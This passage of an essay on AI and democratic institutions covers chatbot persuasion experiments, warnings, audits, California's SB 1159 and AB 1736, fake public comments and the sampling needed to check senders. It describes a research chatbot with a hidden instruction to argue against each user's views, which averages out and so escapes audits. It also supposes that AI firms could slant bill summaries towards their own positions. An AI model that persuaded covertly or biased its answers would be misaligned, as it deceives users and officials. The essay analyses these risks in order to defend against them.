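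Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) distinguishes mobilising from organising, a difference that matters to parties. Mobilising means getting as many people as possible to take a simple action, such as signing or donating. Organising means teaching some of them to recruit others, run meetings and make decisions together. Han compared local chapters of civic associations and found that the most active ones did both.

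AI makes mobilising supporters cheaper but does little for organising them, so a party short of money has a reason to shift towards mobilising. Farrell and Han fear that supporters gathered this way will have no lasting ties. If they are right, the party's leaders would know less about what members think, and one rich backer could take the party over more easily, as Ziblatt describes in Weimar Germany.

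So far this is a prediction. To test it, researchers would need to know whether local parties that adopted AI went on to hold fewer meetings, train fewer volunteers or lose members faster than similar parties that did not. Counts of AI-written emails and advertisements can't show this. Television and direct mail had moved campaigns away from local branches decades before chatbots, so any further effect of AI would be hard to isolate.

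### AI companies as lobbyists

AI companies also try to influence politics through donations, which are easy to confuse with influence exerted through AI. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that opposes that position. These donations, like those banks and oil companies have long made, may greatly affect policy, but they would work the same way if no official had ever used a chatbot, so they are not evidence for premise 3.

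An AI company could combine the two kinds of influence by using its product to lobby. An aide who asks a chatbot to summarise an AI safety bill is using software made by a firm that the bill would regulate. The firm already decides what its product will do in a political office. Copilot, for instance, refuses to criticise a party or a politician. A firm could use the same control to bias a summary, although this default looks even-handed and the House treats it as a safeguard.

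Outsiders could check for this without the companies' help by putting identical questions about pending AI bills to several companies' chatbots, repeating them often enough to average out chance, and seeing whether each chatbot's answers lean towards its maker's published position. A lean would give an aide good reason to check the answers against another company's chatbot or the bill itself. It would not prove that the company intended it, since models learn from text that includes their makers' own arguments.

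## Defences for voters and defences for institutions

A government worried about AI's influence on voters would warn people about chatbots, label machine-made content and monitor what chatbots tell their users. If it were worried about intermediaries, it would check who is writing to officials and look for better ways to learn what the public wants. The measures for voters have better experimental evidence, partly because voters are easier to recruit than agencies are.

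### Warning people about chatbots

David Rand, who worked on the election experiments, has also tested a way to reduce chatbots' persuasive effect. Before a political conversation with an AI system, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, briefly warned some participants that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that somebody can instruct them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

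In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. Taken together, the warnings cut the movement in opinion by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent). Also telling some people in the second experiment which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

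Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the chatbot's side. Some of that movement may not have been persuasion, because the chatbot almost always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. A warning can't reduce that tendency, so the warning may have removed more than half of the real persuasion.

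This result is compatible with the election experiments, in which people knew that an AI would try to persuade them and still changed their views. Because everyone knew, those experiments can't show how much further people would have moved if they hadn't known. Orchinik and Rand also found no significant fall in general trust in AI, which matters because a warning that put people off chatbots would also deprive them of useful information. They have not yet tested whether the warning weakens helpful persuasion, such as conversations that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

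The participants read the warning just before the conversation and gave their opinions just after it. Nobody knows whether someone who read it in spring would remember it in October, when a chatbot includes a political remark in an answer about rent. The company that runs the chatbot is best placed to show the warning, but would have little reason to if it were steering its users.

A warning also can't save more votes than the chatbot would have won. In the earlier example of a million voters, the widest stealth campaign and open conversations with one voter in 20 each gained about 10,000 votes, so a warning that halved either effect would save about 5,000. That could matter in a close race, and a warning of a few sentences costs almost nothing to display.

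### Labels and repeated tests

There is less evidence for labels than for warnings, since researchers have not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes people resist it. California still requires labels under its AI Transparency Act, which covers AI systems with more than a million monthly users, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). The makers of these systems must embed machine-readable marks in the output and offer a free tool for recognising it. Large online platforms must show this information to users from early 2027.

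The tool covers images, audio and video, but the committee's description does not mention text, the medium in which chatbots do most of their persuading. Labels therefore mainly address deepfakes, which made up a small share of the election misinformation that fact-checkers counted in 2023 and 2024. Stronger measures have run into legal trouble. California passed three laws on election deepfakes in 2024, and legal challenges have blocked the two that went beyond disclosure by requiring platforms to remove some material or banning its distribution.

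An audit tests the chatbot rather than individual messages. The auditor asks it the same political questions at regular intervals and compares the answers, as the New York Times did with successive versions of Grok. Publishing the results can prompt companies to fix problems. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers after Gardner's nonprofit tested them.

Chatbots vary their answers at random, so an audit has to repeat each question many times. If a chatbot favoured one side in 50 percent of its answers last month and 60 percent now, an auditor would need roughly 390 answers from each month to be fairly sure of noticing the change. Collecting that many is tedious by hand but easy with software.

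This would still have missed the chatbot that Velez and colleagues built. Its hidden instruction was to argue against whatever the user already believed, so it had little overall lean when averaged over users on both sides. To detect it, auditors would need to use the same app as the public, through accounts with stated opinions and a history of ordinary conversations. This hidden method would be the hardest for audits to detect, but it also moved opinion least. Velez and colleagues argue that open persuasion is easier to regulate than hidden persuasion and more likely to drive customers away.

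### California's two new laws

California already had a law against bots that hide their artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote in an election, but that law does not mention bots that write to officials. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed Senator Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1159, which does address them. Most California laws signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027.

GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) specifies that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" with a right to request records, comment on rules or speak at meetings. It forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a human took part, and it lets agencies use detection tools that meet the standard in the AI Transparency Act. It also protects people who use AI for their own comments, including people with disabilities, provided they don't send far more than an ordinary person would.

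The law may change little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that no agency had been treating AI systems as people, so it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". The section containing the ban sets no penalty and applies only if the forger used AI. Nobody has established that AI was used for the Los Angeles heater emails. Someone who invents residents with ordinary mailing software would have to be prosecuted under another law.

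The provision on detection tools is poorly suited to written comments. Tools built for audio and video might expose an artificial speaker at an online hearing, but they would not show who wrote an email. Even a perfect text detector would not be enough, because the same law lets residents write with AI. An agency needs to know whether a resident endorses the message, and it has to contact her to find out.

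Legislators also heard an exaggerated version of the problem. Cabaldon's statement described the 20,000 Los Angeles comments as generated by AI. A coalition of cities and counties wrote that "many" of the people the agency contacted had not known about the messages, when the number was three. These supporters of the law presumably believed what they wrote, but their evidence was misleading.

A less noticed California law, AB 1736, applies whether or not a campaign uses AI. The state has long banned lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support and from writing to officials in the name of invented people, or of real people without their consent. According to the FPPC, the state's regulator of campaigns and lobbying, the new law extends the ban to employers who hire lobbyists. The governor signed it on 13 July 2026 (GovBuddy, *AB 1736*, 2026). Its wording is aimed at lobbying of state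 officials, so it may not cover a campaign directed at a regional board.

Extending the ban to clients who hire contractors gives them a reason to ask how the contractors got their signatures. But a client can still say it didn't know. In the net neutrality case, the contractors' penalties came to only about a seventh of what the industry had spent on the campaign.

Officials could learn more if every organised campaign had to name the client who paid and the company that sent the messages. Evidence on whether this would make them more sceptical is mixed. Commissioners in North Carolina lost trust in Williams when they discovered how it had gathered support for its pipeline. But congressional aides surveyed by Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues considered letters from businesses more representative of constituents than letters from ordinary people, so naming a corporate sponsor might give a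 campaign more weight with some officials.

### Confirming that senders exist

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019) explains that the federal Administrative Procedure Act does not require commenters to give their identity or agencies to verify it. Takemura reports that South Coast AQMD is considering a secure comment portal, but the agency has not said how it would work.

The simplest check would email each commenter a link to click. That would stop a forger who uses a resident's real name and email address, because the resident would get the link, but not one who invents residents and controls their email accounts. A code sent by post would catch both, but it would take days and use staff time. None of these checks would catch a campaign that recruits real people and misinforms them about the rule.

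Identity checks would also deter some honest people. Oakland Privacy, a group that opposed SB 1159, pointed out that California's open-meetings law lets people comment under an alias or without giving a name or address. A tenant may not want her landlord to find her complaint. Matching names to the voter list would exclude noncitizens and anyone under 18, even though a heater rule affects them too.

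Making the check optional would put off fewer people. Officials would see verified and unverified comments separately and, if they counted comments, would count only the verified ones. An anonymous tenant could still report a fact or make an argument, which staff can judge without knowing who she is. Organised groups would probably get their members verified more reliably than unorganised residents would verify themselves, so even the verified count would favour those groups. An agency could measure how many people the check puts off by randomly giving visitors to an uncontroversial proposal's comment page a form with or without the check.

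AI also helps people who write poorly, have a disability or are working in a second language, which is a good reason to check who sent a comment and ignore how it was written. But good writing gives less of an advantage when everyone has it. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* cites a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. Applicants who used AI got 51 percent more callbacks, but the link between a well-tailored letter and a callback weakened by 51 percent, and employers gave more weight to past work.

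If officials respond to a flood of fluent letters as those employers did, they will rely on whether they know the sender, much as the employers relied on past work. Newcomers who used AI to help them write will then lose out to lobbyists the office already knows. Offices would need a way to hear from strangers that doesn't depend on their writing or contacts, such as choosing people at random.

### How many names to contact

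An agency that has already received a flood of comments can estimate how many are false by asking a random sample of the named senders. The number of replies it needs, *n*, depends on the margin of error it will accept, *m*:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here *p* is the true share of fake comments and 1.96 is the value for 95 percent confidence. The agency doesn't know *p*, so it uses 0.5, which is the safe choice because it gives the largest *n*. It then divides *n* by the share of people it expects to answer. The 2.9 percent in the table is the response rate South Coast AQMD got when it contacted people named on the heater emails.

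| Margin of error | Replies needed | Contacts at a 2.9% response rate | Contacts at 20% | Contacts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 3,337 | 485 | 194 |
| 5 points | 385 | 13,244 | 1,925 | 770 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 36,740 | 5,340 | 2,136 |

At South Coast's reply rate, a 3-point margin of error would require more contacts than there were emails. The five replies it received are far too few even for a 10-point margin.

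The more serious problem is that the formula also assumes that people who reply resemble people who don't. Suppose only 20 percent of the emails were fake, but people whose names were misused were six times as likely to answer because they were angry. If the agency wrote to 10,000 people, 174 of the 2,000 victims and 116 of the 8,000 genuine senders would reply. Sixty percent of the replies would be denials, the same share as in Los Angeles.

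Now suppose that 90 percent of the emails were fake, and that genuine senders were six times as likely to answer because they recognised the subject. Then 174 of the 9,000 victims and 116 of the 1,000 genuine senders would reply, and 60 percent of the replies would again be denials. With 290 replies the agency would report a margin of error under 6 points, yet the true share of fake emails could be 20 percent or 90 percent. Writing to more people at the same response rate would narrow the margin without correcting the bias.

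The agency should instead pick fewer names and try harder to reach them. Suppose it chooses 200 names and uses email, post and repeated phone calls until 120 people answer, and 72 of them deny writing the comments in their names. Then 36 percent of the sample is fake if all 80 people who didn't answer wrote their comments, and 76 percent is fake if none of them did. The range is 40 points wide because 40 percent of the people never answered. It would be 10 points wide if 180 people answered, and it was 97 points wide in Los Angeles.

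Staff should also look up phone numbers and addresses independently, since a forger who controls the email address on a comment would confirm it. They need time to do this before the vote. According to CalMatters, Cabaldon told a committee to imagine a city of fewer than 10,000 people that gets 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a meeting. Reading 20,000 emails at one a minute would take 21 people both days, but a small office could phone 200 people if it can postpone the vote by a week or two.

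When a high share of messages are fake, officials should ignore the count but not hold the fakes against the cause they support. If officials punished that side, its opponents could win by sending clumsy forgeries on its behalf.

### Learning what people want without counting letters

Publishing fewer totals takes almost no resources. The flaw that Marcum and Haddad found in the Regulations.gov counter is gone, but the repair doesn't cover the whole government. Marcum and Paine note that 129 federal agencies do not take part in the site and that several run their own comment systems. One is the FCC, which received the largest known batch of fake comments.

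Agencies can also group copies of the same letter. The Environmental Protection Agency posted 47 representative letters to stand for the mass campaigns on its recent water rule, so officials could read 47 arguments instead of looking at the total number of letters. Grouping gets harder when a language model varies every letter, because staff have to match the reasoning instead of the wording. AI can help with this, but if agencies use it to tally sentiment, they are counting letters again. The Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ.

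If agencies judged comments by their reasons and not their number, as federal law already asks, most astroturfing would be pointless. But this would not protect an agency against the information capture that Wagner describes, and it would favour whoever can pay engineers and lawyers to supply reasons. Elected officials also have a legitimate interest in how many people a rule will anger. The Regulatory Review has published essays that call for discouraging mass comments and others that defend them as democratic.

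A poll shows how many people support a proposal better than a count of emails does. South Coast AQMD would need 385 replies from people named on the emails to estimate the share of fakes within 5 points. The same number of replies from randomly chosen residents would let it estimate, also within 5 points, what the region thought of the heater fee, which is what the board wanted to know. Some residents wouldn't answer the poll either, but pollsters can compare those who do with census figures for age and income and correct part of the difference.

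The New Mexico experiment, in which district survey results changed legislators' votes, is the best evidence for any of the institutional defences. But legislators' offices can't afford a poll on every bill, and pollsters would have to invite people at random addresses to keep out software like Westwood's. Residents with no settled view on heaters would also answer differently depending on how the pollster described the fee.

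A citizen panel deals with that last problem by giving randomly chosen residents time, information from both sides and a chance to question staff. In a 2025 survey of 1,001 US adults by researchers at Ohio State University and a House subcommittee, people rated town halls and deliberative forums as the most effective and trusted ways to reach Congress. Only 10 percent thought AI chatbots were effective. But the survey measured what people like and doesn't show that legislators learn more from panels. Whoever picks the experts can also steer a panel, and a few dozen people can't replace a union or church coalition whose members have bargained for years.

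More staff would help with most of these tasks. Extra aides could phone senders, check a chatbot's summary against the comments, and do research that an office now accepts from lobbyists. But no legislature can hire people as quickly as software can write letters, so the new staff would have to sample and check instead of trying to read everything.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) addressed the problem in 2021 with a recommendation on managing "Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments" (*Adoption of Recommendations*). Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 ACUS began looking for a consultant, for a fee of at most $25,000, to work on a new project on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI. ACUS published a request for comments on the subject on 26 October, but its members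 are not due to consider recommendations until December 2027 or June 2028. The recommendations will not be binding, and they are addressed to the federal government, so a county commission or regional air board would have to choose to adopt them.

### When gatekeepers get stronger

Every check on who may be heard gives power to whoever runs it. The First Amendment Coalition, which also opposed SB 1159, feared that a public body could declare a sender to be an AI and then ignore her records request or omit her comment from the record. The law's section on public records lets agencies use detection tools but gives the sender no way to contest the result. An agency captured by an industry could apply its checks more strictly to the industry's critics than to its supporters.

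Officials can limit this by publishing the rules before comments arrive, keeping excluded messages in the public record with the reason for each exclusion, and letting outsiders repeat the check. Publishing comments is useful on its own. Los Angeles residents could use a search tool to look for their names among the heater comments, with no new gatekeeper. They couldn't have done this with the Bay Area emails, which board members received privately. Publication reduces commenters' privacy, though an agency could publish a name and town without an email address.

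Officials who have already made up their minds can also use suspicion of fake comments to ignore opposition. If the Los Angeles board had favoured the heater rules, it could have used the doubts about 20,000 emails to dismiss the opposition as fake, even though many local governments also opposed the rules. Officials who discard a doubtful count should therefore have to find another measure of opinion before claiming public support. Ohio's siting board did something like this when it set aside the suspect comments and relied on local governments.

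The objection that parties and local newspapers are too weak to defend is harder to answer. Some checks need little strength. Editors exposed Margaux Blanchard, for example, with a few questions. But rebuilding a newsroom or a party branch takes years and money, and its funders gain influence over it. In a town with no functioning paper, giving voters accurate information directly may be the more realistic defence. ChatGPT's link to Democracy Works' voting data, for instance, doesn't depend on local reporters.

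### Which defences depend on the claim

The table sorts the defences by whether they would reduce the greater danger if it lay with intermediaries, with voters, or with either.

| Defence | If intermediaries are the greater danger | If voters are | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about chatbots | Untested on officials | Yes | Two survey experiments |
| Labels on AI images, audio and video | Hardly | A little | Weak |
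| Sender checks and random samples | Yes | No | No trials; one inconclusive attempt |
| Dropping counts and judging reasons | Yes | No | One known loophole closed |
| Polls of randomly chosen residents | Yes | No | One experiment on legislators |
| More staff | Yes | No | Indirect |
| Repeated tests of chatbots | Yes | Yes | Has revealed shifts and errors |
| Naming who pays for a campaign | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
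| Citizen panels | Yes | Partly | Surveys of what people prefer |
| Stronger local news | Yes | Yes | Indirect |

Polls could do harm if chatbots were changing millions of minds, because accurate polls would show the changed opinions and legislators would act on them sooner. Panels are less exposed to this because their members hear both sides before they decide, but panels can't correct what everyone else believes.

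Testing chatbots is a defence for both voters and institutions, because voters, reporters and legislators' aides use the same few products. But an audit for voters would cover candidates and voting rules, while one for aides would cover pending bills and obscure regulations, where bias is harder to notice and fewer people would need to be misled to affect the outcome.

Several of the institutional measures would be worth having even if AI changed very little, because legislators misjudged their districts and contractors faked public comments before ChatGPT existed. The case for warning voters about chatbots depends entirely on how much chatbots persuade them.
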